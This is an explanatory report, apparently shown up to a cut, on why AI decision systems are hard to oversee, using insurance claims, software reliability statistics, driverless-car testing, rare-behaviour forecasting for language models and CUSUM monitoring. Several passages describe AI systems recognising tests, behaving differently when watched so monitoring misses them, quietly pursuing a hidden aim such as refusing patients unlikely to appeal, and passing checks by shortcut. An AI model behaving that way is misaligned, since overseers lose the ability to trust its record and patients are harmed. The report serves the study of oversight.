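# Why AI decision systems are hard to oversee for long, and why they are deployed before they are understood

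## What does overseeing an AI decision system involve?

An AI decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions for an organisation. Some decide which insurance claims to pay, and others renew prescriptions or drive cars. An AI agent takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, such as repairing a computer program. Overseeing any of them means watching what the system does, judging whether that is acceptable, and correcting or stopping the system when it is not. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the record of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce the risks sufficiently.

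Health insurance is a good running example because insurers already use AI decision systems widely and the decisions are easy to picture. Many American insurers pay for a scan or an operation only if they have approved it beforehand, which is called prior authorization. The *2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, based on answers from 93 companies, found that 84% of health insurers use AI or machine learning. The survey was published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. Among insurers selling individual major medical policies, 68% were using or exploring AI for approving prior authorizations, and 50% for detecting fraudulent claims. Because these figures combine "using" and "exploring", they don't show how many decisions software makes on its own. Nearly 92% of the insurers also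 told NAIC that they have AI governance principles modelled on the association's own. An insurer with such principles still has to decide who monitors the system, when they do so, and what power they have to stop it.

### The developer, the operator and the overseer

Suppose an insurer buys a system that reads each claim together with the medical records and decides the claim. The company that built the software is the developer. The insurer is the operator, which uses the system and answers for the results. The overseer is the person, perhaps a nurse or doctor on the insurer's staff, who watches the decisions and can correct or stop the system. The EU's AI Act divides the work in much the same way. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar whose talk appears in the seminar record of Langer and colleagues, explains that the Act requires the "provider" (the developer) to determine what oversight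 a high-risk system needs. The "deployer" (the operator) must then assign the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

No one in this arrangement has everything that oversight requires. The developer knows how it built the software but may never see a claim. The insurer decides how many files the overseer must review in a day. The overseer sees the files but usually has little say over the software or the workload. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that people in the overseer's position can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they were badly placed to prevent.

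In this report, a fault is a decision or action that the operator, with full understanding of it, would reject. This definition uses the operator's standards. A refusal that saves the insurer money and cheats the patient is a fault only if the insurer would reject it or is legally required to. Part of regulators' work in this field is therefore to widen the set of things an operator must reject.

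### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

An overseer is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect until that person approves it. Several American states now require this when health insurers use AI and care is refused. Georgia's Senate Bill 444, effective January 1, 2027, bars an AI system from issuing an adverse decision until a qualified person has completed a review with a clinician's participation, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Iowa lets an AI system do the initial review of a request but forbids insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary on that basis alone. In Colorado, AI may speed up approvals but a qualified human must make the final decision on a denial, according to the bill's sponsors in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*. The stricter rule for refusals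 makes sense for patients, who can lose treatment if a refusal is wrong, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

Requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions does not guarantee that the person will exercise judgment. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma bill that would require a "qualified human professional" to review each determination without requiring independent judgment. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would apparently comply with the bill.

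An overseer is *on the loop* when the system issues decisions by itself while a person watches and can intervene. At the insurer, a supervisor might follow the daily rate of refusals, read a sample of decisions as they go out, and be able to override a decision or halt the system. This costs less than having a person sign off on every claim decision, but it depends on the supervisor noticing trouble in time, and people's attention tends to fade over a long watch.

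The last option is to audit decisions after they have taken effect, by reviewing a sample of closed claims or those that patients contest. Auditors can take as long as they need, but their findings come too late for a patient who has already gone without the operation. They also need records that a person can follow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their steps would have had to read a 7,230-word log. Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the AI Act limits its concept of oversight to the period of use and to someone able to intervene, so an examination that starts only when a customer complains falls outside it.

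Operators can also act before the system starts by limiting its autonomy, or how much it may do without a person's approval. The insurer might let the software pay claims below a certain sum and send the rest to an examiner. Passi and Singh call this steering, and they observe that it is demanding for users, who have to anticipate what could go wrong.

Whichever arrangement the insurer chooses, the overseer needs more than the ability to stop the system. Sarah Sterz and her co-authors, whose account Langer and colleagues include, say an effective overseer must have enough control over the system and its effects, enough access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. A doctor who can reverse any refusal but sees only a one-line summary of the file has enough control but too little information. A doctor whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may have enough of both but still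 lack the right intentions.

### Outputs, methods and aims

An overseer may ask whether the system's outputs are right, whether its methods are acceptable, or what goal it is pursuing. People often confuse these questions, but an insurer, for example, can get a reassuring answer to one while the answer to another is bad.

A system can produce mostly correct outputs by an unacceptable method. In a hypothetical test, the insurer runs its system on 1,000 old claims that careful examiners have already decided. 900 come from ordinary clinics, and all of them should be paid. The other 100 come from one clinic with a habit of improper billing, and 95 of them should be refused. The system approves every claim from the ordinary clinics and refuses every claim from the other clinic. It agrees with the examiners on 99.5% of the claims without using any medical records. Five patients with valid claims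 would be denied payment because of where they were treated. Even the 95 correct refusals would be unlawful under a rule like Colorado's, which requires insurers to base a denial on the individual's medical history and clinical circumstances, and not solely on group data.

Something similar happened in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted procedure is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plentiful data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's true mean, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they went back over the agent's steps. The same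 shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another batch of flies, so method matters even to someone who only wants correct outputs.

An audit can also miss a flawed method if it judges the results by a flawed measure. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview by the American health policy research organisation, describes a commercial algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra help managing their care. Among people to whom it assigned equal scores for risk, those who were Black tended to be in worse health than those who were White. The algorithm used spending on a patient to estimate medical need, and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable conditions. An auditor who compared the scores with spending might well have found them accurate. Finding the fault required asking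 whether spending was a fair measure of need.

Software aims at a result if its decisions tend to bring that result about, including in situations nobody has checked. It need not want anything. For example, the developer might have trained the insurer's system to issue refusals that stand. A refusal can stand because it was correct, or because the patient was too ill or too tired to contest it, so the system might come to refuse the people least likely to appeal. It could still agree with fair examiners on most claims, and every refusal letter could cite a genuine clause of the policy. An overseer who read the letters one at a time would have little chance of seeing the pattern.

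### Why one test before launch does not settle the matter

Testing a system thoroughly once can show that it is plainly bad, but cannot answer all three questions, for several reasons that compound one another. Serious faults may be rare enough that a test of ordinary size contains none of them. Evidence on whether a decision was right often arrives long after the decision, a gap known as the feedback delay. Systems and conditions also change, which engineers call drift. The developer updates the model, doctors adopt new treatments, and clinics learn which wording gets a claim through. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues on similar grounds that regulators should follow how a system evolves instead of asking whether it meets set criteria at a single point in time. Finally, a system may behave differently in a test than in use, because test claims may be tidier than real ones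 and some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Appeals show how limited the late evidence can be. Slides by Carroll (2025) quote a KFF study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insurers run under the US public programme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused prior authorizations, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed a little under 10% of all refusals. There is no appeal evidence on the other 88% or so, which nobody contested. The success rate can't be applied to them, because people presumably appeal when they have a strong case. The figures also cover all refusals, whether or not software had a part in them. Still, they suggest that an insurer relying on complaints to find its system's faults would hear about only some of them, from an unrepresentative group of patients.

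### Wiener and Collingridge

The worry that people will understand a machine's decisions too late is much older than present-day AI. Wiener (1960) described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He argued against a reassuring belief of his day, that a machine produces only what people put into it and so people can always interfere and change its course. His counterexample was a draughts program that learned from the record of its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

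Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he argued that the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is too late to prevent anything. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because the person holding it has to know when to use it. He compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

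The essay is an argument from games, fables and analogies, and its conclusion is conditional. An insurer can interfere with the system by holding every refusal for a day or having a doctor sign each one. But the insurer then loses some of the speed for which it bought the system, and as it removes those pauses, the argument applies more strongly again.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, extended the problem from single machines to whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs his reasoning. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know the harms. By the time they do, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's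 example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems of leaded petrol and air pollution. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI his remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) likewise cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. The insurer could face the same problem. In the first month it can switch the system off and hand the claims back to its examiners, but three years later the examiners may have left and the budget may assume the savings.

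Collingridge's remedy was to choose decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies, such as keeping alternatives open and making performance less sensitive to error. For the insurer, that could mean keeping some examiners in practice. Croy objected that this costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. He thought most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

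The historical record seems to support Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest version implies. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes familiar kinds of harm, and also in civil aviation, where precautions are built into equipment and routines. They have struggled with technologies that have diffuse, hard-to-define capabilities. A claims system is probably closer to the manageable cases, because wrongful refusal is an old harm that insurers can recognize. A general-purpose agent with access to many tools looks more like the difficult ones. But even the claims system only partly meets Collingridge's test of correctability. An insurer can cheaply reverse a wrongful refusal once it knows of one, but patients and doctors contest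 fewer than one refusal in eight.

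## How long must a system be watched before its record means anything?

An insurer that can't count on patients to report its system's mistakes can have its own staff check the decisions. If doctors review 1,000 decisions and find no errors, the system could still be deciding one claim in every 1,000 wrongly, since a system with that error rate would produce a clean sample of that size more than a third of the time. How much a clean record proves depends on its length, on how many errors the reviewers would have missed, and on whether the system and the claims it handles have stayed the same.

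### The rule of three

Let *p* be the fault rate, the chance that any one decision is a fault. If decisions are independent of one another, the chance that *n* decisions in a row are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the fault rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

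(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 faultless decisions, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faultless decisions.

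The bound's 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a clean run of 30,000 would occur at most one time in twenty. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good.

Reviewers also miss some faults. If they catch a fraction *d* of all faults, they see faults at the rate *d* × *p*, and the number of decisions needed rises to 3/(*d* × *p*). Reviewers who catch half of all faults would have to check about 60,000 decisions without finding a fault. An insurer that learned of wrongful refusals only from appeals would need many more. If patients contested wrongful refusals at the 11.7% rate in Carroll's Medicare Advantage figures, and won every time, the insurer would need about 256,000 refusals without a successful appeal.

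A test this strict also fails many good systems. A system with a true fault rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the target, has only a 37% chance of making 30,000 decisions without a fault. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. An insurer can allow for an occasional fault by planning a longer test. If one fault occurs in *n* decisions, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs about 47,000 decisions. With two faults, it needs about 63,000. But the insurer can't explain away a fault, restart the count and report only the decisions without faults.

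Independence between decisions is the assumption most likely to fail without anyone noticing. If claims arrive in batches of ten from the same clinic, on the same form, for the same operation, the system will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong. In that case, 30,000 decisions carry about as much information as 3,000.

Delayed feedback lengthens the wait. Suppose the insurer's system decides 5,000 claims a day and doctors review 200 of them, reaching 30,000 in 150 days. Suppose also that evidence on each decision takes a year to arrive, because it takes that long to learn whether a patient who went without a scan had needed it. The insurer then waits about 17 months for the complete record, while the system decides some 2.6 million claims. If the system's true fault rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerable level, it would make about 1,800 faulty decisions before the first evidence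 of any of them arrived.

### Software that must almost never fail

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is modest by the standards of aviation. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is less extravagant than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

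No one can confirm such a rate by watching, because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use the same starting point as the rule of three: if software fails on each input with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

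Fixing bugs during testing helps less and less, because the bugs that often cause failures are found early and the ones that remain rarely cause one. In one set of experimental data that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, testers had run the system for 22 times its average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, they had run it for 70 times the average. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of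 running.

Butler and Finelli's analysis includes an exception for systems that receive few inputs, which is relevant to insurance. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail during a ten-hour flight. A system that handles one input a day has far fewer, and if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could establish the same tiny failure rate in 1.3 years. An insurer can likewise rerun a year of old claims over a weekend. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For a claims system, checking the answers is nearly all of the work. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to judge a file properly, 30,000 files take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

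Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from another direction, by working out what a clean record allows someone to predict. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches the system run for a time *t*₀ without a failure. For that observer, the chance that the system will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours of perfect operation gives even odds of another thousand. For the insurer, 30,000 faultless decisions give even odds that the next 30,000 will be faultless too. For 95% odds, the insurer could look ahead only about 1,600 decisions, roughly a third of a day's claims. An observer with good reasons to trust the system from the start could be more confident, but the reasons would have to be very strong. In one of their examples, an observer can test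 for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure. That observer has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless cars made this a question of public policy. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

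The figure of 275 million miles assumes perfect performance, and the required distance grows quickly without that assumption. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars really were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion miles. Safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve because there are fewer failures to count.

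These times assume 100 cars, and they shrink in proportion as the fleet grows. With 10,000 cars, 275 million miles would take six or seven weeks and 11 billion miles about five years. But a developer with 10,000 cars on the road has already deployed them, so it can get part of the evidence for safety only by taking the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will have them too. Since crashes are much more common than deaths, he estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year. Kalra and Paddock's own figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles.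 Thomas (2016) replied on the same list that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers, since a million miles on dry suburban roads is little evidence of how safely a car drives on icy mountain passes.

Bishop's proposal has merit, but it requires a million miles without any crash, and Google's cars had already been in 11, most of them too minor to report to the state. Showing a 20% improvement in the crash rate would take 65 million miles. The proposal also assumes that crashes lead to deaths about as often when software is driving as when a person is. Software might have fewer small collisions and still occasionally make a grave mistake that no sober driver would make. An insurer faces the same problem when it counts frequent small errors, such as wrong billing codes, to judge the risk of rare serious ones. The count is useful only if both kinds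 of error have the same causes.

### Evidence from outside the record

Engineers trust aircraft and bridges without watching them for a million years, because they have other evidence. The question is how much of that evidence applies to software.

If a developer's earlier systems have all worked well, a similar new one probably will too. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, the new system still has a one in ten chance of falling short. The formula applies only if the new system resembles the old ones in every respect that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

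Stress tests are another standard method. If a beam holds three times its intended load, an engineer can be fairly confident that it will hold ordinary loads, because beams respond smoothly to weight. Software often fails only on particular combinations of inputs, so a claims system that handles a 400-page file may still mishandle a two-page one with an unusual date format. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing as a good way to find bugs but a poor way to measure reliability.

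An operator could also buy two systems from different developers and let each check the other. If their failures were independent, two systems that each failed once in 1,000 claims would fail together once in a million. Experiments with separately written programs found a much smaller improvement, partly because some inputs are hard for every program, so when one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Mathematical proofs of a program's correctness apply only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out whatever goes wrong.

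Simulation has improved the most. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. They now question the accuracy of the tests rather than their length, because the simulated environment may not resemble the real one and the "oracle", the procedure that determines the right answer, may not be trustworthy. If a claims system is tested against the decisions of past examiners, those decisions are its oracle. If the examiners wrongly refused some kinds of treatment for years, the test will count the same refusals as correct, however many claims it simulates.

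Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that their first paper set no fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be. Other writers had cited it for one, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. What can be shown depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar view, recommending statistical testing while recognising that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way. Where the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini think the operator must deploy with limited confidence, hold back, or openly accept a lower standard at first. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise as a technical finding.

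With patient human review, the insurer can detect ordinary wrongful refusals that occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. But review is not enough to detect a fault that would do great harm once in ten million claims, so any confidence about such a fault has to come from something other than the system's record.

### Forecasting faults that nobody has seen yet

Many newer decision systems use a language model, which is software that is trained on large amounts of text and generates replies to queries. Because these models usually choose their words partly at random, the same query can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by putting 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its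 single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test that tried each request only once would have missed nearly all of these harmful replies.

Because a model's replies to the same query vary randomly, testers can sample many replies to estimate how likely the query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

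The testers estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query and rank the queries by it. They note the value that only one query in 100 exceeds, then one in 200, and so on. They convert each value to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory suggests that, towards the top of the ranking, these scores should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The testers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use. From 1,000 test queries they can then estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be, even if no reply in the test was harmful.

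Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

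This improves on the rule of three, which can only bound the rate of faults that testers have failed to find. But it assumes that a curve continues beyond the data, and the researchers checked this only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. In practice, people use a new system in ways its testers did not think of, and someone trying to abuse it will keep changing the query.

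Later researchers have tried to measure rare behaviour with fewer samples instead of extrapolating to it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the chance of rare events. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves much more often, collect its harmful replies, and correct for the adjustment. If the altered model is 100 times likelier than the original to produce a certain reply, each appearance of that reply counts as a hundredth of one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, for which the ordinary method needs 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that innocent rewordings of a query could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. A low measured risk for one query is therefore weak evidence that the same request in other words is safe.

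Altering the model requires access to its inner workings, which a developer has and an insurer buying the software usually doesn't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only queries and replies. To reach a rare behaviour, testers start with a set of queries, keep the fraction that produced the most extreme replies, generate new queries close to those, and repeat. If each stage keeps one query in ten, a behaviour reached after four stages has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10,000, and finding it takes far fewer than 10,000 queries. Eshra and colleagues used the method to look for replies that run on far too long in ten openly available models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

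The queries behind these estimates come from a mathematical recipe that strings together words from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in use, which an operator would want to know. They also note that OpenAI's "deployment simulation", which tests models on conversations resembling those of real users, gives estimates that relate directly to actual use but lose precision once a behaviour becomes rare enough. So far an operator can seldom have both realistic queries and good resolution of very rare faults.

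Rare faults matter when a system handles many queries. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query happens once a day on average in a system that answers a million queries a day.

### Why a record expires

All of these calculations treat past and future decisions as draws from the same pool. In use, the pool keeps changing.

Software updates are the clearest case. A developer who fixes one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the system. To be sure that the repaired system is at least as reliable as before, someone has to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If the change is small, the old record is still some evidence of reliability, but nobody can say exactly how much.

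A change of users can also make a system's record a poor guide, even if the software stays the same, because a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one setting from a record in another. An insurer that tested its system on claims from office workers would need to test it again after taking on a mining company.

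The human record used for comparison also changes. Kalra and Paddock report that the death rate on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A driverless car that matched the 1994 human rate and never changed would have had a death rate nearly 60% higher than that of human drivers in 2013.

Even long and successful use doesn't guarantee future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American Bell system's telephone switches, which contained complex software. The switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

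The effect on the insurer's figures is severe. Suppose that the developer updates the model every three months. At 200 reviews a day, doctors check about 18,000 decisions by each version. Even if they find no fault and miss none, the rule of three supports a claim of no better than 1 in 6,000 before a new version arrives. If the evidence takes a year to come in, the insurer never has a complete record of the version in use. It always learns about a system that the developer replaced months earlier. (Some regulators now have rules about which updates to an approved system require a new review.)

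The insurer can carry over part of the old record by running the new version on the 30,000 claims that doctors have already reviewed and comparing the two sets of decisions. If they differ on 1% of the claims, doctors need to look at 300 files instead of 30,000. This catches an update that has broken something that used to work, but it won't detect faults on kinds of claim that the old sample doesn't contain.

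Butler and Finelli noted that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing than the amounts the two researchers had already shown to be impractical. An operator facing drift can't recertify the system every day, but it can watch for signs that something has changed.

### Catching a change while it happens

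Comparing each week's fault rate with last year's, and investigating whenever the difference is statistically significant, will eventually raise a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, each check has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm if the fault rate hasn't changed, so 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer, but testing each week separately also discards the evidence that builds up across weeks, so it can miss an increase too small to stand out in any one of them.

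Engineers who monitor production lines often use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small pieces of evidence as they arrive. Suppose reviewers normally find faults in 1% of decisions, and the insurer wants to know quickly if the rate has doubled to 2%. The insurer updates a running score after every reviewed decision.

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each fault adds 68 points.
3. Each sound decision subtracts 1 point, but the score never goes below zero.
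4. When the score reaches a fixed threshold, the insurer investigates.

The points come from comparing how likely each outcome is at the two fault rates. A fault is twice as likely at a rate of 2% as at 1%, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. A sound decision is slightly less likely at 2%, by a ratio of 0.98 to 0.99, whose logarithm is −0.01015. A fault is therefore about 68 times as strong evidence for the higher rate as a sound decision is against it.

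At the normal fault rate, the score loses about 0.3 points per decision on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. At the doubled rate, it gains about 0.4 points per decision. The method is quick because the score stops at zero. Without that rule, a year of good performance would build up a large negative total, and if the system then deteriorated, the score would have to climb all the way back before anyone noticed.

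The insurer still has to choose the threshold. A low one brings frequent false alarms and a high one brings delay. For the claims system, with 200 reviews a day, the approximate figures are:

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms at a 1% fault rate | Average delay in noticing a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 350 points | 12,000 reviews (60 days) | 700 reviews (3.5 days) |
| 550 points | 100,000 reviews (500 days) | 1,200 reviews (6 days) |

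The higher threshold cuts false alarms to about an eighth but adds two and a half days of delay. Until the alarm, the system keeps deciding 5,000 claims a day, and the doubled fault rate adds 50 faults daily. That makes about 175 extra faults by the time of the alarm with the lower threshold and about 300 with the higher one. The better choice depends on how disruptive an investigation is. If each alarm means switching the system off for a week, having 500 days between false alarms may be well worth the extra faults. The lower threshold is probably better if a doctor only has to spend an afternoon with the files.

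CUSUM tracks what reviewers find, which may differ from what the system does. If tired reviewers begin to miss half the faults they used to catch, a doubling of the fault rate would not raise the score. A system that behaved differently when watched could escape this monitoring altogether. The score also doesn't reflect the kind of fault, so if a system stopped making trivial errors and began wrongly refusing cancer treatment at the same rate, the change would not trigger the alarm. An insurer can reduce that last risk by keeping separate scores for serious faults or particular groups of patients, although each additional score adds false alarms.

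Jones and colleagues suggest a monitor for language models that could react before any fault occurs. The operator would track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and use it to forecast how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. Because the queries would be real and recent, the forecast would depend less on the assumption that test conditions match actual use. They offer this as an extension of their method and did not test it on a live system.

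Very rare faults are still hard to monitor. CUSUM's speed depends on how many faults reviewers see, so detecting a change takes about a hundred times longer if the normal rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. With the lower threshold, noticing that the rate had doubled would take about 70,000 reviews, or nearly a year at 200 a day. If it also takes a year to learn whether a decision was right, the alarm would sound almost two years after the change.

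## Can good behaviour under observation show what a system is aiming at?

A claims system could correctly decide every claim that doctors review and still mishandle the rest. If the system responded to something that distinguished the reviewed claims, no amount of reviewing would reveal the problem. The rule of three and CUSUM both rely on reviewed decisions being a fair sample of all decisions. That assumption is less safe for AI models, many of which can recognise a test, than for a bridge, which is no stronger on the day of an inspection. Even seeing every decision a system will ever make might not reveal its goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

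### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Someone who loses a game of chess may have played badly or lost on purpose, and the same moves fit both explanations. Onlookers assume the player was trying to win because they already believe that most players want to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this ambiguity into a mathematical result. They were studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. They split a person into two parts. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, so it represents the goal. The planner *p* turns the goal into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour, written π, is what comes out when the planner works on the goal:

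*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees π and tries to work back to *R*. But for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the goal and always produces π. As a result, several odd explanations fit any record perfectly:

- The system has no goal and just behaves this way.
- The system's goal is to do exactly what it does, and it succeeds every time.
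- The system has the opposite goal and always picks the action that serves it worst.

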